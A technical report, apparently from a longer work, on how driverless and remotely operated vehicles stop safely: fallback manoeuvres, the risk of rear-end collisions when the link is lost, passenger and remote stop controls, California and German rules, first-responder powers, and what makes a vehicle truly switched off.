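The last step is to keep the vehicle where it stopped. ISO calls this standstill management and shows it as a separate state that follows the minimal risk condition. Nobody is aboard to pull the handbrake if the vehicle starts to roll, so the vehicle should apply a mechanical hold itself and confirm from the wheel sensors that it is not moving before it shuts down any system that could still stop it.

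### When the ADS itself is lost

ISO treats the MRM as a function of the ADS, so a failure that disables the ADS also prevents an MRM. The vehicle must then rely on failure mitigation, a simpler backup outside the ADS. The Consortium says a vehicle would need this backup if, for example, many sensors failed at once, perhaps in a swarm of insects, if the backup power failed after the main supply, or if the vehicle had no countermeasure for a cyber-attack. In each case the Consortium prefers a controlled stop in the path of travel to letting the vehicle coast until it stops or hits something. Failure mitigation also needs its own connection to the brakes, because an attacker who controls the main computer could otherwise cancel the stop.

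Failure mitigation usually leaves the vehicle in its lane. Ackermann's Safe Halt is designed to improve on this when the main sensors or the planning software fail. It comes from UNICARagil, a publicly funded German project that built four driverless prototypes for city streets. During normal driving, the main planner also calculates an emergency path from the vehicle's current position to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt stores the latest path. If a monitoring system detects that the ADS can no longer continue the trip, it hands control to Safe Halt, which follows the stored path.

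Safe Halt also has its own sensors, used only to check that path for obstacles. Ackermann found that earlier designs relied on the main sensors or on worst-case predictions of how other road users would move. Predictions from the last good sensor data may be adequate for an immediate stop, but become less useful as the manoeuvre gets longer. With separate sensors, the car can keep moving long enough to leave the traffic.

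The car slows quickly to a creep, holds that speed, and then stops gently at the end of the path. Slowing from 50 to 10 km/h removes 96% of the car's kinetic energy, so any later collision would be much less severe. Ackermann wants the creep speed to be low, but not so low that it surprises drivers behind. The rapid slowing at the start may also surprise them and is probably the riskiest part of the design.

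Safe Halt cannot leave its stored path, so if a parked delivery van blocks the path, the car has to stop behind it. The system also depends on the main planner having chosen a path the car can physically follow. Ackermann checked the design against requirements and test cases, and recommends validating it in public traffic. The results support the claim that the system works as specified, but do not show how many crashes it would prevent.

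Safe Halt still needs electrical power and working controls. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Beyerer, Doll and colleagues) describes a system designed for a complete electrical failure, such as one caused by lightning or an electromagnetic attack. It stores a brake pressure instead of a path to follow. At least four times a second, a small computer predicts where the car would go if the steering wheel stayed at its present angle, then sets a valve to the pressure that would give the safest stop along that curve. A watchdog signal keeps a second valve shut. If the electrical system fails, the signal stops, the second valve opens, and stored hydraulic pressure reaches the brakes through the valve the computer has already set, with no further need for electronics.

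A railway crossing complicates this design. As the car approaches, the best valve setting is at first one that stops the car before the tracks, but at some point it changes to one that stops the car beyond them. The valve needs about 50 milliseconds to move between the two settings, and a failure during that time could leave the car on the tracks. Beyerer and his co-workers therefore added a switch that selects a fixed braking force, such as full braking, while the valve is moving.

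Beyerer and colleagues tested the hardware on closed sites and the planning software in simulation. In 36 stops from speeds of up to 80 km/h, with a person holding the wheel straight, the car's sideways position after 90 metres had a standard deviation of just under one metre. In 70 other runs, with anti-lock braking disabled as it would be in a real failure, stopping points for the same starting speed and valve setting differed by less than six metres. This is accurate enough to keep a car roughly in its lane on a straight road, but a planner would have to leave a generous margin before a level crossing. The team had not built the lock that would hold the steering wheel, and did not estimate the overall gain in safety.

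The team wanted a driver to be able to overpower the steering lock, so the lock would be simpler in an empty vehicle. A complete electrical failure is harder to handle, because it also cuts off the hazard lights and the radio, leaving the stopped car unlit and out of contact. When a car suddenly loses contact, the operations centre has to assume it may be standing in the road and send somebody to its last known position.

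### Losing the radio link

An ADS, unlike a remote driver, can keep driving within its ODD after the vehicle loses its link to the operations centre. For an empty vehicle, continuing towards better coverage is usually better than stopping immediately, which could leave it where staff cannot contact it. But it cannot ask for help or receive an order to stop until the link returns, so the operator should limit how long it may drive out of contact before it must park.

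A remotely driven vehicle has no driver once its link is lost, and many designs respond by braking immediately to a standstill. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may be unacceptable even on city streets, because the driver behind can't see that the connection has been lost and so doesn't expect the vehicle to brake, as they would if they saw a red light or a child stepping off the kerb.

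The team tested the argument with drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road. They selected about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was clearly following another and simulated the front vehicle losing its link and braking. They varied how hard it braked and how long the driver behind took to react, and used two models of that driver. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision, as a range across the two models.

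| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Gentler braking by the front vehicle reduces the gap the driver behind needs to avoid a collision. Let v be the speed of both vehicles, τ the reaction time of the driver behind and b the deceleration of the front vehicle. If both brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of v × τ, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 2 seconds. If the front vehicle brakes half as hard as the one behind, the gap needed falls to b × τ², or about 7 metres. However, the front vehicle's stopping distance doubles from about 28 to 57 metres, and nobody is steering it. Gentler braking therefore protects the people behind but puts anyone ahead at greater risk,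 and the simulation did not count collisions with people ahead.

These percentages apply only when another vehicle is following, so they are not the chance of a crash each time a link fails. The scenes come from successive frames of recordings on one stretch of road, so the same pair of vehicles can appear many times. The two driver models also give very different results at longer reaction times. The study cites 2 seconds as a reaction time for the large majority of drivers and 2.5 seconds from American road design guidance, but many drivers probably react faster. The comparison between firm and gentle braking is more reliable than any single figure, because gentle braking produced fewer collisions under both models.

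Brettin and colleagues point out that a truck driver who runs into the empty, remotely driven car may be hurt, and that the impact may push the car onto a pavement. Even if the truck stops in time, the vehicle behind it may not.

Neither ordinary driver assistance nor a reserved stopping corridor solves the problem. Driver assistance can keep a car in its lane, but its designers assume that a person is supervising it, and the supervisor has just been disconnected. The remote driver could be required to keep a corridor ahead of the car free for it to stop in, but a long corridor forces the car to drive slowly and may be impossible to keep clear among parked vehicles, while a short one requires almost full braking, which brings back the danger of being hit from behind.

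### Hard braking on real streets

A US investigation of the robotaxi developer Zoox shows that this danger exists outside simulations. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened case PE24015 in May 2024 after reports that Zoox vehicles had braked suddenly and other road users had run into them. The investigation covered 258 vehicles, and its closing summary is *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). Using Zoox's data on hard-braking events, NHTSA concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian, and three caused injuries.

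Zoox filed recall 25E019 on 13 March 2025, acknowledging that its software may have reacted over-cautiously in some circumstances and braked hard for collisions that were not going to happen. The company had released corrected software to all affected vehicles by November 2024. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, after Zoox presented data indicating that the update had resolved the problem.

The summary attributes the braking to commands from the ADS and does not describe it as a response to a failure, so the case does not measure the risk of fallback stops. The four collisions also cannot be converted to a rate without the distance driven. But a motorcyclist following a car cannot tell whether it is braking because of a software error, a lost link or a broken sensor. The people hurt in such a stop may also have much less protection than the car drivers in the simulation. This is a good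 reason to reserve hard braking for actual obstacles and for failures that leave the vehicle unable to detect what is ahead.

### Remote operation only where a safe stop is possible

If braking on the spot is a poor response to a lost link, the vehicle needs a better one before anybody drives it remotely. BSI's guide to remote operation calls for enough onboard self-driving ability to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) when the link fails. Germany's regulation on remote driving also requires this function but does not specify its design in detail. SAE's J3016 leaves loss of the link to failure mitigation.

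In May 2026 Brettin and colleagues proposed turning this requirement into a limit on where remote operation may take place. Staff should remotely drive or assist a vehicle only in places and conditions where it can complete an MRM without the link. Their example is a construction site outside the ODD of the ADS. The ADS requests help at the edge of the site, and a remote operator takes the car through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car, and the ADS has to stop it in surroundings it was not designed for. The proposal would rule out remote operation on the site unless the car had a system that could stop it safely there. This could be a dedicated system similar to Safe Halt, although ISO treats the MRM as part of the ADS.

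The main advantage of the proposed rule is that the operator no longer has to show that the link will almost never fail, because a lost link interrupts the trip but does not by itself make it unsafe. Such reliability would be very difficult to show, since the link depends on masts and network traffic that the operator does not control.

The rule's disadvantage is that it would exclude some of the places an ADS cannot handle, which are mainly where companies want remote staff. At a construction site, a backup system would have to recognise workers, trenches and temporary lanes, but only well enough to stop safely, which should be easier than driving through. The proposal is also still a concept with an example, and no trials show how much territory would remain. A remote driver can also cross the boundary without noticing, so developers would have to build a reliable way to detect the crossing.

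The team accepts that exceptions might be justified when people are in danger, for example to rescue them in a natural disaster. There is little reason to make such an exception for an empty car waiting at roadworks. If it has stopped in a reasonable place, it can stay there until a crew arrives or the road clears.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at around 9 p.m. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides. Several passengers were afraid to get out. The police reported no injuries. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, which draws on a police statement and Chinese media reports.

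One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner. A screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and left. This account suggests that the car still had electrical power and a working voice link after it stopped, but that staff failed to reach it in time.

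Police gave a preliminary explanation of "system malfunction", without further detail, and Baidu made no immediate comment. That explanation is too vague to show whether the cars chose the wrong manoeuvre. If a service shared by the fleet failed while each car's ADS still worked, the cars could probably have driven to the roadside. Stopping in the middle lane would then have been a design error, and the designers would have to change how the cars respond to losing that service. If a fault disabled the ADS in every car at once, a stop in the lane may have been all that failure mitigation could achieve. The designers would then need a separate backup, such as Safe Halt, which does not share the faulty software.

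If the cars had been empty, nobody would have been trapped or had to choose between sitting in a stationary car and walking across a fast road. A remote driver could have tried to move a car to the edge of the road without putting a passenger at risk, and crews could have gone first to the cars that most endangered other drivers. Suppose that 20 crews each need 15 minutes to reach and clear one car. Clearing 100 cars would take 75 minutes, but if 20 of them were in ring-road lanes and the crews went to those first, the lanes would be clear after 15 minutes.

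On the other hand, nobody would have been inside a car to press an SOS button or notice that the promised help had not arrived. The operations centre would have depended on signals from the cars and calls from people driving past, who may not know exactly where on an elevated road a car has stopped. For an empty fleet, the time limit on each stop therefore has to cover the crew's arrival as well. If no crew reports reaching a car by the promised time, the case goes to somebody with the authority to send another crew or ask the police to close the lane.

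Many cars stopped at once, as in the San Francisco gridlock. The cause of such an outage may also lie outside the fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco brought many Waymo cars to a stop, according to the Los Angeles Times. An operator can reduce the risk by installing new software on a few cars first, and by making sure that a car can reach the roadside without any service that the whole fleet shares. It can also rehearse the loss of each shared service on a closed site, with enough cars to find out whether they all try to stop in the same place.

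## Emergency stop and remote stop

A vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre when it detects a fault or reaches a limit, whereas a person demands an emergency stop because of a danger that the machine may not have noticed. In a factory, a press operator might see a colleague's sleeve caught in the tooling. On a street, a pedestrian might see a child crouching behind an unoccupied delivery vehicle, but it is not obvious what the pedestrian should do next.

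### Emergency stops in machine safety

The 2006 edition of ISO's machinery standard ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. Its replacement, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), requires the function to work at all times and to override other functions without weakening other protective measures. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the machine must then stay stopped until somebody resets the control.

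ISO (2015) does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. A designer can decide this once for most factory machines, but for a car the answer changes from one second to the next. The same stop may save a cyclist who has fallen in front of the car and kill a motorcyclist following too closely behind it.

IEC 60204-1, the companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

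- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. Friction or a mechanical brake brings them to rest, with no further control.
- Category 1 uses the machine's power to stop it under control, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also stops the machine under control, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1. A remote stop leaves the vehicle powered and able to move again, so it corresponds to category 2 and would not qualify as an emergency stop under that rule.

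Cutting power at once suits a press because the ram travels only a short distance, a mechanical brake holds it as soon as the power goes, and no other machine is approaching from behind. A car at 50 km/h that loses only its drive power, and slows at a gentle 0.3 m/s², rolls for more than 300 metres. If the cut also disables the brakes and steering, the car cannot avoid obstacles as it rolls unless it has a backup, such as the stored brake pressure in the design by Beyerer and colleagues. A vehicle in traffic therefore needs power to stop, and afterwards to run its hazard lights and radio link, so even an off control must cut energy selectively.

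### The passenger's stop button

The nearest equivalent in a robotaxi is a control in the cabin. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from the industry's Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, describes how the car should respond when a passenger uses this control in dangers such as a cabin fire, violence between passengers or a collapsing bridge. The car should first look for a place to stop out of traffic. If none is immediately available, it should make a controlled stop in its lane. It may then switch on its hazard lights and wait until the fleet operator or someone else authorises it to continue. The Consortium also recommends immediate feedback, either a spoken message or noticeable braking, so that the passenger knows the control has worked.

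The design departs from factory practice in its precautions against misuse. ISO requires a single action to trigger the stop, whereas the Consortium suggested that two motions might be needed, along with warning labels and careful placement. The added caution is sound because a needless stop in fast traffic can cause a collision, while one in a factory mostly interrupts production. But a second motion also slows down a frightened passenger, and may prevent one with limited use of their hands from stopping the car. The Consortium recognised the accessibility problem and called for research into which deterrents work. It also left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop once it has begun.

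Another industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, later published a best practice that separates two passenger controls, which its executive director, Edward Straub, described in WardsAuto. An emergency stop commands the car to make a controlled stop, and fleet staff may restart it afterwards. An emergency call connects the passenger to fleet staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. The group recommends that every fleet vehicle have one or both. Under that wording, a car with only an emergency call would comply, but its passengers would have to rely on fleet staff to stop it.

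### Who can demand a stop when nobody is aboard

No one can use either control in an empty car. Remote staff, the emergency services and bystanders are best placed to act in the passenger's place.

California intends remote staff to have a stop command whatever their job title. A draft of the testing rules from California DMV (2026), the state's vehicle licensing department, required remote drivers and remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, where it would remain without performing any function in autonomous mode. The department's final rules on commercial service, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise provide for a minimal risk condition that a remote assistant triggers. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* reports that the department changed its definition of a remote assistant to match SAE's after companies objected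 to the original. So even under the industry's preferred definition, an assistant in California may have to make a safety-critical intervention, a role that Aurora says assistance cannot have.

The usefulness of a remote stop command depends on how well the operator can see the road. British guidance allowed trials without a safety driver aboard if a remote operator had the same oversight of the vehicle as a driver aboard would have. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could demonstrate equal oversight. A remote agent who shares responsibility for twenty cars and looks at one only when it sends a request for help does not have it.

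Police officers and firefighters can see the scene but usually have to act through the company. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (FindLaw, 2025) has applied since 1 July 2026 to vehicles that operate without a human operator aboard. The manufacturer must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that connects an official beside it to a remote operator within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the vehicle has an on-site override, police and firefighters must have access to it and receive training.

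Bystanders have no comparable right under the statute. Its definition of emergency officials includes dispatchers, so a bystander can call 911 and reach a dispatcher, who may then call the company. This may take minutes. Standing in front of the car may work faster, because the ADS should stop for an obstacle, but designers should not count on people doing that.

A stop control on the bodywork would be more direct. Nobody can press a button on a car that passes at 50 km/h, so the control would mainly serve to keep a stationary vehicle from setting off, or to halt a delivery robot at walking pace. It would also let any passer-by strand a car for fun. As a compromise, the button could hold the vehicle still for a minute and open the voice link, after which a remote worker would extend or end the hold. A prank would then delay the vehicle by a minute, and somebody who has seen a child under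 the car could tell the remote worker while the vehicle is held.

Any such control needs to be in the same place on every vehicle, because a fire crew with a four-minute response time cannot look up the make and operator on the way. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a suburb of Phoenix, said companies should standardise how firefighters immobilise a car, open its doors and reach remote staff.

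### Driverless haul trucks in mines

Mines have operated haul trucks with empty cabs for well over a decade. ISO 17757, the international standard on the safety of autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers the truck and its control system together. Typically, only people with training and permission may enter the autonomous area, and they carry a radio transmitter with a stop button or have one in their vehicle. Pressing the button stops the autonomous trucks within range, or in the whole area, without approval from the control room. The trucks are also generally set up to stop if they lose the radio network.

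This arrangement lets the person in danger, who is likely to notice the danger first, stop the truck. It works because the mine knows who is on site and site rules keep other vehicles at a distance from the trucks. Neither condition holds in a city. If everybody there carried a transmitter, somebody would soon use it to stop cars on a busy road with human drivers close behind.

Emergency scenes are more like mines, because speeds are low and the people in charge are trained. A fire engine could carry a short-range transmitter that stops every driverless vehicle nearby, whichever company runs it. The companies would have to agree on a common signal and a way to disable stolen transmitters. The crew would also need an equally quick way to move a car that had stopped across their hoses.

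### The links in a remote stop

To stop a vehicle remotely, a person must first notice the need to stop and decide to act. The command must then be authenticated, transmitted, executed and confirmed. The vehicle keeps driving until it executes the command.

A remote worker who is already watching the right camera can notice a problem in about a second. Otherwise, the worker depends on an alert from the ADS or a telephone call. A caller also has to identify the car, which is hard when a dozen identical white cars are in the street. Large, visible fleet numbers would help.

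The worker then decides whether stopping is better than driving on, which may take some thought if the vehicle is in a motorway lane. An operator can save time by deciding some cases in advance. For example, it can tell staff to stop a vehicle first and investigate afterwards if they suspect that a person is under it.

Authentication checks that the sender is entitled to give the command. The California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defence against cyber-attacks, including false control commands. Software can check a digital key in milliseconds, but an agent who answers a call from someone claiming to be a firefighter has little evidence to confirm it, and the California statute prescribes no method. The damage from a false stop command depends largely on how many vehicles it stops, ranging from a nuisance if it stops one car to a possible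 repeat of the Wuhan outage if it stops a hundred at once. It would be reasonable to make a single car very easy to stop and to require a second person's approval to stop a fleet.

Transmission time varies with the network. In a letter to the US road safety regulator, Senator Markey reported that companies set themselves different latency standards for remote assistance, and gave this as one reason for federal oversight (Markey, 2026). Average delay is a poor guide for an emergency stop, because the emergency itself may congest the network, as when thousands of people at an accident start sending video.

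A remote stop can fail if the command goes through software that is malfunctioning. If the main planner must process the command but has frozen, the car will not stop. The command therefore needs its own route to the brakes, or at least to the failure mitigation system.

Confirmation lets the sender know that the vehicle has stopped. If the screen shows "stopped" as soon as the command is sent, a firefighter may step in front of a car that is still moving. The display should distinguish between a command sent, a command received and a standstill that the wheel sensors have measured.

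### How far the vehicle travels first

The distance a vehicle covers between the appearance of a danger and coming to a stop is d = v × t + v² ÷ (2b), where v is its speed, t is the time before braking starts and b is the deceleration. Suppose a remote worker is watching a car driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. The video reaches the worker 0.15 seconds late, and noticing the danger and deciding to stop take 1.2 seconds. Authentication adds 0.05 seconds, transmission 0.15 and the build-up of brake pressure 0.2. The total is 1.75 seconds, in which the car travels about 24 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² adds about 16 metres, so the car stops after about 40 metres.

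If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, an ADS that detects them and starts braking within 0.3 seconds stops the car after about 20 metres. A longer delay can leave the car still doing about 40 km/h when it reaches them. The table shows how far the car travels before its brakes act at each delay. The 30-second delay is California's legal limit for answering the telephone, and the other delays are illustrative.

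| Origin of the stop | Delay before braking | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS detects the danger | 0.3 s | 4 m | 1 m |
| Remote worker is already watching | 1.75 s | 24 m | 5 m |
| Remote worker opens an alert | 10 s | 139 m | 28 m |
| Company answers an official's call | 30 s | 417 m | 83 m |

The last row is optimistic, since it leaves no time for the conversation.

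A faster network would not change these results much. In the example, the two transmission delays account for only about 4 of the 24 metres, and most of the rest comes from human reaction time. A remote stop therefore cannot replace the ADS's own emergency braking, and a safety case should not count it as protection against somebody stepping into the road. A remote stop may also come too late at low speed. If a stationary car sets off with a person beneath it, it may injure them within the first metre. The second movement in the 2023 Cruise crash lasted only seconds, so a remote worker would have had to be in contact before it began.

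A remote stop is useful against dangers that take longer to develop. It can stop an empty car before it reaches a flooded underpass a kilometre away, or stop a car that has a loose panel hitting the road or that keeps returning to a closed street. It can also hold a stopped car in place while somebody finds out what happened.

### When no signal arrives

A car that keeps driving unless it receives a stop command will also keep driving when the link is broken, even if the operations centre has sent the command several times. The design therefore needs to define what the car does when the signal is lost, as it does for a stop command.

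The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that the operations centre repeats at fixed intervals. If the vehicle receives none within a set time limit, it acts without further instruction. The limit is difficult to choose. Suppose each of 1,000 cars loses its link ten times a day for more than one second, and once a day for more than 30 seconds. With a one-second limit, the fleet makes 10,000 unplanned stops a day, each of which exposes somebody behind to the risk that Brettin and colleagues simulated. With a 30-second limit, it makes 1,000, but a car at 50 km/h may travel more than 400 metres beyond anyone's control before it reacts.

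The response to a lost link can also be gradual. After two or three seconds without a signal, the car could discard any manoeuvre that a remote worker had approved but the car had not begun, because the approval may be out of date. After 30 seconds it could start looking for a place to park. A remotely driven car cannot wait that long, because it has lost its driver. A car that is stationary when the link fails should normally stay where it is.

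If the car does not confirm that it has stopped, staff should assume that it is still moving, warn anyone at the scene and resend the stop command another way, such as over a second mobile network.

The California DMV requires a redundant communications network and continuous monitoring of the link. Manufacturers must also describe what the vehicle can do if the link fails or deteriorates, but the rules let them choose the response. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles is stricter. Each vehicle has a technical supervisor, a person who oversees it remotely, and the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link breaks. The operator therefore has to plan routes around gaps in coverage, because a vehicle that enters one may stop there even if it has no other fault.

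### Requests and commands

A demand to stop can be a request, which the ADS may weigh against what its sensors show, or a command, which it must obey. The 2019 passenger stop is formally a request, but it is closer to a command because the car always stops and the ADS chooses only where.

The argument for making an emergency stop a command the ADS must obey is that someone demands a stop because the ADS may have failed to detect a danger. If the ADS can override the stop whenever its own sensors show a clear road, it will do so in the cases where it has missed the danger. But remote staff also make mistakes, as the school bus incident in Austin showed, and an immediate stop in the wrong place can kill.

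A deadline would reconcile most of this. After receiving a stop command, the ADS might have eight seconds to find a place out of traffic before it had to brake in its lane. A separate command could require an immediate stop, with only a few exceptions that designers specify and test beforehand, such as clearing a level crossing first. The ADS would still steer and control the braking, and could brake more gently if a truck were close behind.

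The ADS should make a last check of the path before obeying an order to move, and refuse if the path is unsafe, since refusing usually causes only a delay. German law makes roughly this distinction between orders to stop and orders to move. The technical supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the vehicle must decline any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies that would endanger people, and must instead go to a minimal risk condition.

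### Orders from public authorities

An official at a fire may want to keep every driverless vehicle out of several streets, not just stop one. California's statute, passed as Assembly Bill 1777, allows this through an emergency geofencing message. The official identifies the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary means, and says how long the restriction should last. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official can extend the period if necessary. An agency that wants to use the system gives notice, and the manufacturer then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send and receive messages, so a fire department needs to arrange access before its first emergency.

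The two-minute limit applies to instructing the fleet, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. California DMV first proposed rules that went further than the statute, then brought them into line after companies objected. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, also asked for the statutory wording, so that emergency officials would decide how long a restriction lasts. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an unsigned article, misreads the duty as clearing the area within 120 seconds, but correctly says that a car stuck in gridlock cannot obey an order to leave, however promptly it arrives. The article also states that no official had issued such a message by late July 2026. If so, nobody has measured how long the process takes.

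In two minutes, a car at 30 km/h covers a kilometre, enough to enter the emergency area, cross a fire hose and drive out the other side. The geofence is therefore best at keeping away cars that are still some distance off. The crew needs the voice device or the override for a car already at the scene.

The order also mainly requires cars to move. A car that has been in a collision or has an unresolved fault may be under an inhibit, and a geofencing message should not release that inhibit. The fleet software has to exclude such cars from the instruction and report to the official which ones will not move. Under the California DMV's draft rules, remote staff may not move a vehicle during a traffic stop or inspection until an officer directs them to.

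The statute exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from the voice device and override provisions, but not from the telephone line or geofence provisions. An official beside a driverless truck may therefore have to telephone the company. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech think federal law may displace some of California's design requirements, including the voice device, because vehicle design is largely a federal matter.

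The federal regulator, NHTSA, has so far relied on pressure. On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what he called a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. He cited vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison rejected the argument that these are rare edge cases and called the failure a "functional insufficiency". He announced meetings with developers by the end of the month and said the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers.

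The letter contains no technical standard, response time or test. It also gives no count of incidents or distance driven, so readers cannot tell from it whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun drafting new safety guidance and performance standards, which could eventually supply what the letter lacks. Morrison's main demand is that the vehicles recognise an emergency scene themselves. This would remove the slowest steps in stopping a car, because a firefighter would not need to find a telephone number if the car stopped for smoke and flares. The crew would still need a stop command for cars that fail to recognise the scene.

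## What a true off control does

A firefighter who has to reach under a stopped car needs to know that it will stay still. A remote stop cannot guarantee this, because whoever stopped the car can also restart it remotely. A true off control prevents any software or remote command from moving the vehicle until a person physically acts on it. A control that still lets such a command move the vehicle is only a stop or an inhibit, even if it is labelled "off".

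The test covers powered movement only. A vehicle that passes may still roll down a slope or give somebody an electric shock.

### Seven common measures

| Measure | What it still permits | True off? |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the operator's hotline | Staff can release the car or move it remotely | No |
| Remote stop | A later command or a software fault can start the car | No |
| Disengaged ADS | Staff may be able to re-engage it or drive the car remotely | Only if any further movement takes an act at the vehicle |
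| Ignition switch | If the switch only signals a computer, the computer can restart the car | Only if it breaks the power circuit itself |
| Disconnected 12-volt battery | A second supply may keep the low-voltage circuits live | Only if there is no second supply |
| Cut high-voltage loop | The car can roll, and its battery stays charged | Yes, if the switches that the loop controls open |
| Chocked wheels | The motors can still turn and may push the car over the chocks | No |

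A disengaged ADS is probably the easiest of these to mistake for off. In Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a car that police have pulled over leaves autonomous mode, flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate, and stays put until a Tesla representative re-engages the mode or moves the car remotely. This is a latched inhibit with a remote reset. It protects a police officer at the window well enough, but a paramedic under the car would be relying on the representative not to re-engage or move it by mistake.

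An open door is harder to classify as a true off control. Waymo and Tesla both design their cars not to drive themselves while a door is open, and someone normally has to close the door by hand. But this safeguard depends on software reading a door sensor correctly, and any passer-by can end it by pushing the door shut. Tesla advises crews to block the door from closing.

Tesla also asks crews to "cage" the car by placing objects in front, behind and on both sides, where its cameras can see them. A crew that cannot contact Tesla should do this before touching the car. The cage works only if the ADS recognises the objects and stops for them, so it offers little protection if the ADS has failed. Chocks also fail the test, but they are the only item in the table that resists rolling, and both companies want crews to use them.

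### Layers of energy isolation

An electric car has two electrical systems. A high-voltage battery, at 400 volts in the Tesla and Zoox vehicles, drives the motors. A low-voltage system powers the computers, lights, locks and radio. It runs at 12 volts in Waymo's Jaguars, 16 in Tesla's Model Y and 48 in the Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi normally built without a steering wheel or pedals. Heavy switches called contactors connect the high-voltage battery to the motors, and they stay closed only while low-voltage current holds them. A crew can therefore make a car safer in stages, one of which is cutting the low-voltage current to disconnect the battery from the motors.

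- Driving authority: disengaging the ADS leaves every circuit live, and the motors can still turn.
- High voltage outside the battery: opening the contactors removes the motors' supply, but the lights and radio can keep working.
- Low voltage: removing this supply opens the contactors too, and leaves the car dark and silent.
- Stored energy: nobody can remove all of this at the roadside. The battery cells stay charged, high-voltage parts can hold their charge for about two minutes, and an airbag that has not deployed may still do so.

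Crews open the contactors by cutting a wire called the first responder loop. The loop carries low voltage, so nobody has to cut a high-voltage cable. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) specifies cutting the loop twice and removing the piece between the cuts, so that the ends don't touch again. Cutting the loop also disconnects the airbag circuit, but the windows and seats still move if the low-voltage system is intact.

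Of the seven measures, cutting the loop comes closest to a true off control for a vehicle in the street. No command can undo the cut, and the hazard lights and voice link should keep working. The one weakness of cutting the loop is that it cannot open a contactor that excessive current has welded shut. Tesla tells crews to treat high-voltage parts as live even after the cut.

Disconnecting the low-voltage battery may not shut off the low-voltage circuits, because a converter can still feed them from the high-voltage battery. Tesla's full shutdown therefore requires crews to cut both the loop and the low-voltage battery's negative cable. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the Jaguar, also specifies cutting both the battery's negative cable and the cable from the converter. A separate 12-volt battery in the boot still powers parts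 of the driving system afterwards, so its computers may keep running, but the car should have no power to carry out their commands.

### Lockout and the person who holds the key

Factories use a procedure called lockout to protect people who work inside machines. A worker shuts the machine down, opens a switch that physically disconnects its energy supply, and locks the switch open with a personal padlock. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it won't run. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a padlock, and the supply stays off until all of them have removed theirs. Under US workplace rules, a push button or selector switch does not count as the disconnecting device, because it acts only on the control circuit.

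With a true off control, the person at risk keeps the key and so decides when the danger is over. With most driverless vehicles, the company makes that decision. A firefighter can ask the company to hold the car still, but has no key to keep that would prevent someone else from releasing it.

Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, has a control that comes closer to lockout. Amber beacons on the truck flash when it is immobilised. To disable the truck manually, a crew can open a box on the driver's side of the cab and turn the "Clear to Launch Switch" to OFF. The ADS then cannot re-engage without authorisation from Kodiak's Command Center. The switch passes the test if somebody must also turn it back by hand, but fails if authorisation alone is enough. Kodiak advises crews to approach from the passenger side and use the truck as a barrier against traffic, but the switch is on the driver's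 side, which faces the traffic when the truck is on the right-hand shoulder of an American road.

Waymo's Jaguar has a high-voltage disconnect under the rear seat, with a key that a firefighter can turn to OFF and remove. Waymo presents it as an electrical precaution, but a firefighter who keeps the key has something very like a personal lock. Firefighters have to climb into the car and lift the seat to reach the disconnect, so it is of little use to a crew that has only seconds.

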